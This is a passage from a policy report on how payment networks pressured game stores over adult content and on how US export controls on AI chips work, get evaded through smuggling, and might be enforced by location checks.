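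Valve acted first, adding a rule around 15 July against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content". Its spokesperson told 404 Media that payment companies had notified it about certain games and that it was retiring them because losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam. Valve reportedly removed hundreds of games. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* cautions that developers and shops withdraw games every day for other reasons, so outsiders can't tell from the public listings which ones Valve removed under the new rule. Valve did not answer when the reporter asked where developers could read the processors' standards.

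On 23 July itch.io went much further and hid every page marked as adult from its search and browsing pages, more than 20,000 games according to some reports. People who had already bought the games kept access to them. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained why it had done more than Steam. Valve approves each Steam page before it appears, so it knew roughly what it was selling and could pick out particular games. Itch.io lets anyone publish at any time, had over 2 million pages, and didn't trust the tags users put on them. It also said a company of its size had limited ability to "push back".

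Collective Shout had identified games on Steam partly by searching for the word "rape". Such a search is adequate for a protest letter, but itch.io could not rely on one to decide which pages could safely stay, so it hid them all during a review.

Some of the hidden games had little in common with *No Mercy*. *Last Call* is an autobiographical game about domestic abuse and recovery, told through poems, with no explicit images. The developer Robert Yang learned from social media that his game *Radiator 2* had disappeared from search. Several outlets also listed *Consume Me*, an award-winning game about eating disorders, among the games affected, but PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* later carried a correction from itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, who said the game had been missing from search since 2018 for unrelated reasons. Collective Shout's founder, Melinda Tankard Reist, said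 the campaign had never aimed to hide all adult games.

About a week later, itch.io restored the free adult games, but the paid ones had to wait for talks with the payment processors. Any harm a game does to its players or to other people would presumably be the same whether or not it was free, so the distinction reflected the payment companies' exposure rather than the games' content.

### Who asked for the removals?

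Valve and itch.io said publicly that pressure from payment companies made them act. Nobody seriously disputes this, but people disagree about where the pressure came from.

Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (1 August 2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform. It said it allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, "including illegal adult content". Visa also denied directing the shops to remove particular games.

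Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with the payment processors and their acquiring banks instead. Valve had told the processors that its policy since 2018 was to try to distribute any game that was legal to distribute. According to Valve's statement in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, the processors rejected that answer, citing Rule 5.12.7 in Mastercard's rulebook and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

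Stripe, one of itch.io's two processors, gave a third version. It said its banking partners' restrictions prevented it from supporting content designed for sexual gratification, although card networks generally support adult content, as Stevivor's *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation* reports.

These statements are compatible. Mastercard could have said nothing about any particular game, while a bank read Mastercard's rule and Collective Shout's letter and decided not to take the risk. None of the companies quoted the messages between Mastercard and the banks, so we don't know whether Mastercard prompted the banks in some more general way.

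Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which is public, forbids any transaction that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage the company's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. Its examples include anything that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour. The rule therefore covers some lawful purchases, although Mastercard's statement of 1 August might suggest otherwise.

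The wording of Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 resembles the test that American courts have used for obscenity since *Miller v. California* in 1973. Under that test, a work is obscene only if, among other things, it is patently offensive and, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A court applies the test to one work at a time after hearing both sides, whereas a bank applying Mastercard's rule has to guess what Mastercard would think of thousands of games that neither company has played. The bank faces substantial penalties if it fails to act on a complaint.

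The threshold formula for blocking explains why such guesses are so cautious. Suppose a game earns a shop $1,000 a year, and losing card payments altogether would cost it $10 million. The shop should drop the game if the chance of that loss is greater than 1,000 / 10,001,000, or about 1 in 10,000. Here *p* is the chance that a bank will object, so the result doesn't depend on whether the game harms anybody. Each company in the chain can make the same calculation about the company above it, and a vague rule makes each less sure that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

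A clearer rule, even a strict one, would change the calculation for many games. A developer who knows that Mastercard bans a particular kind of scene can remove it, and a shop can keep the rest of its adult games without worrying about them. After the first announcement, itch.io published a list of prohibited themes from the card networks' rules, but admitted that many of them "can be argued either way".

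### Liability for serving a site

Card networks have long worried that courts would hold them responsible for what merchants sell. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa*, decided in 2007, a publisher of nude photographs sued Visa, Mastercard and others for processing payments to websites that sold stolen copies of its pictures. The publisher had sent them notices naming the sites. A federal appeals court in California ruled for the card companies by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the copying took place on the websites and could continue without cards. It added that a network can put financial pressure on a site by refusing to serve it, but that this is different from controlling the site's actions.

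Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, because he thought that taking payment was an essential part of selling stolen pictures and that the networks' contracts gave them all the power they needed to make merchants stop. Pornhub's loss of card payments 13 years later gave some support both to his opinion and to the majority's view that the networks had no control. The networks had enough influence that the site removed most of its videos within days, but it stayed open without the cards.

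Fleites sued MindGeek and Visa in June 2021, and 33 other plaintiffs have joined her under the name Jane Doe. Visa argued that letting the case against it proceed would upend its industry. Manne, Stout and Sperry (2022), in *Fleites v. MindGeek Contemplates Significant Expansion of Collateral Liability*, also opposed holding a payment network liable for its merchant's content. In July 2022 the court refused to dismiss the claim against Visa and found it could infer that Visa "intended to help MindGeek monetize child porn", as VICE reported.

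The case later passed to another judge, Wesley Hsu, who dismissed all the claims against Visa in 2025, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu let part of it go ahead. Payments Dive reports that the surviving claims fall under a federal anti-trafficking law and California's unfair competition law. Hsu permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim, but the surviving trafficking claim also alleges a conspiracy under the federal statute.

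The rewritten complaint succeeded because it described more than routine payment processing. According to Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments*, the decisive allegation is that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment although it knew that illegal content was widespread there. McGrady (2026), in *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), quotes Hsu's description of an alleged agreement that "minimizes the visibility of illegal conduct". A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Payments Dive that Visa had excused MindGeek from its usual standards because of MindGeek's payment volume.

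At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Hsu therefore did not find that Visa did these things, and the plaintiffs still have to prove them. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that, on the same day, Hsu also dismissed claims against the hedge funds that had lent money to MindGeek.

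Visa faces 14 related cases, so the theory of liability matters even before a trial. If liability depends on a network giving special treatment to a merchant it knows is breaking the law, the network can protect itself by applying its own rules evenly. If a later court found that general awareness of abuse somewhere on a large site was enough for liability, the network's safest course would be to drop every site that lets users upload sexual content.

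### Liability for refusing one

Payment companies also face pressure from the opposite direction. This pressure dates back to Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice programme that began in 2013 and investigated banks and payment processors for serving fraudulent merchants. Around the same time, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had a published list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included lawful businesses, such as pornography and ammunition sales, alongside outright frauds. Critics accused the government of using banks to shut down businesses it disliked. The Justice Department ended the programme in 2017.

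People still disagree about how much of this was deliberate. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but found that the list had given some bank executives the impression that the FDIC discouraged them from serving those merchants.

In his executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, President Trump took the harsher view, calling the operation a "systemic means" of pushing banks away from lawful but disfavoured businesses. The order gave banking regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from the guidance they use to examine banks. Decisions about customers must instead rest on individual, objective analyses of risk.

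Rule 5.12.7 is clearly a reputation-risk rule, but Mastercard wrote it, and the order mainly instructs regulators. The order defines unlawful or politicised "debanking" to include refusing a customer because of lawful business activities that the company "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A processor that drops an adult game can reply that it did so for a commercial reason, to avoid a fine.

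The FTC announced that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent warning letters to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard on 26 March 2026. In the letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) described two ways that refusing service could break consumer protection law. A refusal may be deceptive if it contradicts the company's terms or what customers reasonably expect. It may be unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Ferguson also warned Visa not to tolerate unlawful refusals by the banks on its network, so a network could not avoid blame by saying that a bank made the decision.

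Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, call the letters "a meaningful expansion" of the government's campaign. The letters may still do little for adult games. Ferguson wrote mostly about customers whom companies reject for their political or religious views, and he mentioned lawful business activities only in a quotation from Trump's order. The deception argument is also weak against Rule 5.12.7, because a merchant who has agreed to Mastercard's "sole discretion" has little reason to expect anything else.

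The unfairness argument is stronger. The ACLU had made it on behalf of adult performers in 2023, arguing that they couldn't avoid the injury by switching platforms because virtually every platform accepts Mastercard. Ferguson also cited the networks' market power. Ferguson and the ACLU would probably disagree about which customers most need protecting, but both can use the same legal test.

A payment company can obey the warnings in both directions when the facts are clear. The FTC sued Nuvei for allegedly serving a business that defrauded its customers, and the March letters don't protect fraud. The facts about user-uploaded sexual content are often unclear. A company that keeps a site may face a suit like Fleites's, but if it drops the site, the lawful performers there may complain to the FTC. The company would be safer if it could show which facts it relied on, but it depends on the site's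 records for those facts.

### The arguments over payment pressure

The best argument for using payment companies in this way is that victims had nothing else that worked. Someone who finds a video of her own abuse online may not know who uploaded it, and Section 230, a US law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. If the site removes one copy, another user can upload a new one. Kraakman's first condition for a gatekeeper's duty is serious misconduct that no practicable penalty would deter, and it seems to apply here as well as anywhere. Speed matters too, because each view adds to the injury. Pornhub removed most of its videos ten days after Kristof's column, but five years after Fleites filed her lawsuit, the court was still deciding which claims could go ahead.

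Payment pressure was fast partly because nobody had to hear from the people it affected. Lawful performers lost videos and income without any chance to object. The pressure was also incomplete, since according to the lawsuit Fleites's videos still circulate on other platforms, some of which may not take cards at all. Both objections have some merit, but the victim would still have no other remedy. They are better reasons to let uploaders appeal and to apply the same rules to every site than to exclude payment companies from enforcement.

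Collective Shout made much the same argument about Steam. It said Valve had ignored its letters and only payment companies could still make Valve listen. Its campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, told TweakTown that being unable to buy rape games on popular platforms was "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights". But the analogy with Pornhub is weak, because nobody was abused to make the games. Collective Shout's case rests on the claim that such games encourage real violence against women, which is much harder to establish than the harm to a girl whose video has 2.7 million views. A ban that is a minor inconvenience to players may also be a serious loss to the game's developer, as it was for creators whose paid work on itch.io disappeared overnight.

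The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has a more general objection, the "reverse Spider-Man principle" that with great responsibility comes great power. If the law or public opinion holds a company responsible for what its customers do, the company has to acquire the means to monitor them and turn them away. People will then demand that it use those means against other conduct, and it can no longer say that it is unable to. This seems to have happened with the card networks. In 2020 they showed that they could change what Pornhub carried, and in 2025 campaigners asked them to do the same to fictional content on Steam.

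One possible reply is that Volokh's principle counts against broad duties much more than narrow ones. A network could demand proof of age and consent wherever real people appear, and leave fictional content to the law of the countries where it is sold. Campaigners would still write letters, but a bank could point to a rule with a clear limit. Mastercard's 2021 requirements on identity and consent come close to this narrow duty. Its ban on purported illegality and its brand rule go well beyond it, and the processors reportedly cited the brand rule to Valve.

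The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, doubts that payment companies should judge content at all. It argues that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure are too far from users to understand the context of what they post, and can usually act only by cutting off a whole site. This argument fits the threat to itch.io very well, but it fits the 2021 rules less well, because under those the site decides about individual videos and the network checks that it has a procedure. Still, the site decides knowing that the network can cut it off, and a performer whose video it rejects has no contract with Mastercard and nobody there to appeal to.

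## Export controls on AI chips

Any harmful use of an AI chip comes after the sale, so the exporter has nothing to check that is comparable to an existing video, for which a pornography site can request documents before publication. The same chip can run a translation service one day and a weapons simulation the next, with no change an outsider would notice.

The exporter knows the chip's model and speed, the number of chips, the buyer and the delivery address. A customs officer can open a crate, compare the labels with the paperwork and count the contents. The buyer and the final destination are harder to confirm because most of the evidence is paperwork. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, points out that the US system relies on end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods and where, and that smugglers have falsified them. Many chips also pass through Taiwan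 and several companies in Southeast Asia, so the manufacturer may know only the first buyer in a chain.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, has based its chip rules mainly on a chip's speed and destination country.

### Total processing performance

The rules measure speed by *total processing performance* (TPP). To compute it, take the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. (A bit is a single 0 or 1. AI programs often use short, imprecise numbers because a chip can process more of them per second.) Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is:

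1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half as many as on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, nearly the same score as for 8-bit numbers. Without multiplying by bit length, Nvidia could have halved the chip's official speed by quoting the 16-bit figure. When the scores differ, the highest one counts.

Total processing performance (TPP) suits a licensing office because a laboratory can measure it, a seller can't easily disguise it, and it means the same thing for chips from different makers. But it leaves out other things that make a chip useful. The H200 has the same TPP as Nvidia's older H100 but reads data from memory about 40% faster, which helps AI models running on it respond to users more quickly.

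### Chips designed around the rules

In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition reflected the fact that companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with links slowed to 400 GB/s. It later slowed the links on the much faster H100 to make the H800, which scored more than three times the threshold but needed no licence.

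The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It dropped link speed as a condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls. It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a designer splits a chip that scores 4,800 into three that score 1,600 each, every one is well below the threshold, but a buyer can install all three and have the same computing power. Their density is the same as the original's, so a density limit still applies to them. To get under that limit, the designer has to spread the performance over more silicon, which costs more.

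Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the limits of the 2023 rule. The rule's lowest tier covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9. The rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. This made the H20 useful for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the Commerce Department required a licence for them in April 2025.

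| Chip | TPP | Feature that decided its treatment | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s links | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s links | No licence required until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density of about 2.9 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s memory | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The US government allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, but this time China restricted imports. In December President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as much as the H20. On the same day the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a ring that smuggled chips, including H200s, to China, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*. A White House spokesman said there was "an obvious difference" between licensed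 sales and smuggling to unknown buyers. The chips were the same, so the difference had to be in what the government knew about the recipients.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms and took effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously refused licences for such chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, falls just within those limits.

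Some of the rule's conditions are much easier to check than others. The bureau can be fairly sure of the chips' speed because an independent American laboratory must test every shipment, although it may test only a sample of the chips. The exporter's sales records should show whether China's share of a model stays within the cap of half the total TPP that customers in the United States have received.

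For the rest, the exporter depends on what the buyer tells it. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no military user will get remote access to them. It must also submit the buyer's description of its customer checks and a list of expected remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass the *weights* of any model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to users the licence doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees. Customs officers won't see the weights leave, because they are a computer file.

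The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to confirm relevant parts of these certifications routinely. But its officials can visit a Chinese data centre only if China lets them in, and once there they would see racks of chips and perhaps the current jobs. They would have to rely on what others told them about earlier jobs.

### The case for limiting a whole country

Before 2022, US rules relied mainly on restricting chip sales to China's armed forces while letting civilian companies buy freely. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that advanced chips, and AI models trained on them, can help design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. A civilian company can train such a model and give it to the armed forces, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages this kind of sharing. A ban on military buyers would not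 prevent it, because the ban would cover only chips that the armed forces order under their own name.

Suppose 2% of the chips sold to Chinese civilian companies end up doing military work, and nobody can tell which ones. Under the threshold formula from the start of this report, refusing all the sales is better only if one chip in military use does more than 49 times as much harm as refusing to sell one for civilian use. Officials who support country-wide limits evidently believe something like this about the fastest chips.

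Some critics told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its 2022 rule was so complex that smaller companies would "over-comply" and refuse legal trade. The bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations and added five "red flags" to help exporters recognise suspicious orders. It also rejected calls for longer notice, arguing that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

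Other critics doubt that refusals prevent much harm. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument in May 2026, saying that the Chinese company Huawei had a record year and is "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). A refusal achieves nothing if the customer can buy an equally good chip from Huawei. David Feith, a former US national security official, disputes that the chips are equally good. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) describes Nvidia's H200 as far beyond anything China can produce at scale.

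A limit on the whole country also lets the Chinese government decide who gets the chips that arrive. If it supplies the army first, the shortage will fall on online shops and start-ups. This is a serious objection if the military jobs are small, such as running a simulation on a few hundred chips, because no plausible limit would keep out so few. The objection is weaker if the danger comes from the most capable AI models. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, so a country-wide shortage could delay it no matter who is training it.

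The January 2026 rule fits poorly with the original reasoning because it requires exporters to certify that a use is civilian. The country-wide limits were supposed to make that distinction unnecessary, since nobody could verify it. The limits on speed and quantity still make sense by themselves, but the H200's score is more than three times the level officials considered too dangerous in 2022.

### Evidence of smuggling

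All of these rules depend on the exporter knowing where its chips are going. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling servers to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment, all in April and May 2025, but they also allege the front company couldn't have stored or used most of what it ordered.

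The company was reportedly OBON, based in Bangkok. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), the researcher Erich Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier could have made this comparison from the order and public figures, without knowing how the servers would be used.

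In most of the alleged cases, Grunewald finds that a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than its business seems to need. In one case, financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is apparently a drone distributor, and its supplier was part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes the filings. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

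The US relies heavily on exporters' compliance departments to notice suspicious chip orders, which Fortune (2026) described as a supposed "cure-all". Those departments work for companies that earn money on every sale. According to the FTC, the payment processor Nuvei kept processing payments for a merchant it had reason to distrust, and the fees involved were tiny compared with a $2.5 billion chip order.

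### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal. According to Grunewald, US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

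Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had located "substantially" all the chips, without giving a number, and Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Either the audit first missed 50,000 chips in storage, as Nvidia's account implies, or the $4.6 billion of sales included a very large smuggling operation. Outsiders don't have enough information to tell which, and the two operators' denials are a reason not to take the recount on trust.

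A chip seller can check who the buyer is and where the chips are shipped, but these checks may not reveal who later uses the chips or for what. A customer can pass them and then resell the chips or rent out computing power remotely. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped Chinese companies evade export controls.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing with concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had long denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but he told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny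 over AI and national security*). Because this admission went against Nvidia's interests, it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not show how much.

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also testified that he had learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that the company was later unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. So Nvidia had a warning and could refuse further sales, but by then it had no control over the chips already delivered.

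### Estimates of the total

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every estimate of the total number of smuggled AI chips is an extrapolation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It stressed that this was a range of possible outcomes based on known cases rather than a count.

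Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It counted them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed counts as 2.5. One estimate added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median was about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, and its median was about 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

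Some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both methods, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which Epoch based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch published in April 2026, before Nvidia announced that it had found most of Megaspeed's missing chips. Epoch had allowed for the possibility that none of those chips were smuggled, but Nvidia's announcement, if accurate, would still lower the estimate somewhat.

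The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Gigawatts measure power, so the number of chips depends on how much each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. The number would be considerably lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the server.

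The estimate comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. Outsiders can't check it, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

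The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues answer that shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price that only AI servers reach. They value the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. These figures are strong evidence that AI servers are reaching China by indirect routes, but they don't establish the 1.5 gigawatts, and licensed H200s may explain part of the gap.

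The trade figures exist because Chinese importers have little reason to hide these chips from their own customs service. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is legal. China's government therefore has much of the information that American officials want, and publishes some of it only as totals.

### Location checks

A chip that could report its own location would remove much of this uncertainty. In the most ambitious design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is in or near southern Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres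 away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, but there may be a legitimate reason for this. Suppose that a maker has exported a million chips, that smugglers have taken 50,000 of them and disconnected them from the network, and that 2% of the others are in storage, broken or offline for security. Then 69,000 chips are unresponsive, and 72% of those are smuggled. In the check on a million accounts, only one flag in a hundred was correct, because the base rate was much lower. Inspectors could also start with customers whose chips have stopped responding in large groups.

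In the Megaspeed case, 50,000 chips would probably have stopped responding whether they were in warehouses, as Nvidia maintains, or in China and offline. Inspectors would have known a year or more earlier that they needed to look, but someone would still have had to check the warehouses. The method also fails if smugglers can extract a chip's secret key, because they could then leave a cheap device in Malaysia to respond in the chip's place.

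Even a perfect location check would have shown nothing wrong with the chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba, since those chips were where they were supposed to be. A location check can't detect who is connected to a chip or what it is computing.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The department could accept signals from the chip or periodic inspections of the approved site. It could also accept statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

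A company's statement and a physical inspection would add very different amounts of information. The statement would add little, because it is a declaration by the company, like an end-user certificate. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. A smuggler could also bring in chips just for the inspection. The objection is sound, and inspectors can address it by arriving unannounced and recording serial numbers.

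In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia's engineers could therefore very probably build a rough location check, though one that resists a determined smuggler would be harder.

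The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. Supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Scott backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Effects on Chinese AI

China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, according to a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. Legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million of these, and smuggling supplied the rest, using the median estimate. Epoch puts the smuggled chips at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million and a Chinese share of between 8% and 9%. That share is small for the world's second-largest economy, home to several of the largest internet companies, and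 would be hard to explain without the controls.

Prices also suggest that China is short of chips. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If China had all the chips it needed, as Huang said in May, few people would pay that much and take the trouble. Part of the premium may reflect a preference for Nvidia's software over Huawei's rather than a shortage. But Huang was also arguing for permission to sell, and buyers' behaviour is better evidence than his claim.

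China's own government has restricted imports of the H20. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Trump approved the sales. American policy can't fully explain the low number, because by then the US was willing to consider licences.

The controls have been less successful at keeping Chinese developers away from the best chips. Grunewald calculates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces may identify the type of chip, but they don't show whether a developer smuggled it or legally rented it in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues write that many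 American start-ups now rely on Chinese models, which suggests that scarcity has not stopped Chinese developers from making good ones.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, though nobody can measure the delay without knowing what Chinese companies would have built otherwise. It is much less certain that they have slowed China's weapons programmes, which is their official aim. A total in H100-equivalents does not distinguish computing power used for a shopping site's recommendations from that used for a missile simulation, and the public evidence includes no breakdown between civilian and military use.

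The controls may also become less effective over time, because every refused sale gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but would rather have Chinese developers rent American chips abroad than do without them, because the profits go to American companies and the US can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly. The US government viewed such rentals less favourably in a rule it issued on 19 November 2026.

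## The November 2026 US rule on renting restricted chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that US rules kept it from buying. Export law deals with items that move from one country to another. When an engineer in Shenzhen runs a job on a server in Malaysia, only data crosses the border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power this way, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

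In 2024, Reuters found an example in Chinese procurement papers. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia could not have sold the university either chip without a US licence. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, for a project the papers did not specify. Reuters noted that US rules did not forbid the arrangement.

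The purchase became public only because the university's tender papers were in an open database. A private company's purchase would have left no such public record. Amazon had the account and the payments, but the university bought through an intermediary, and even the published papers didn't show what the chips were for.

### Knowing what a model is for

In May 2025 the Commerce Department tried to restrict harmful chip rentals based on their purpose. Its guidance warned that a supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train an AI model for a customer based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training could need a licence too.

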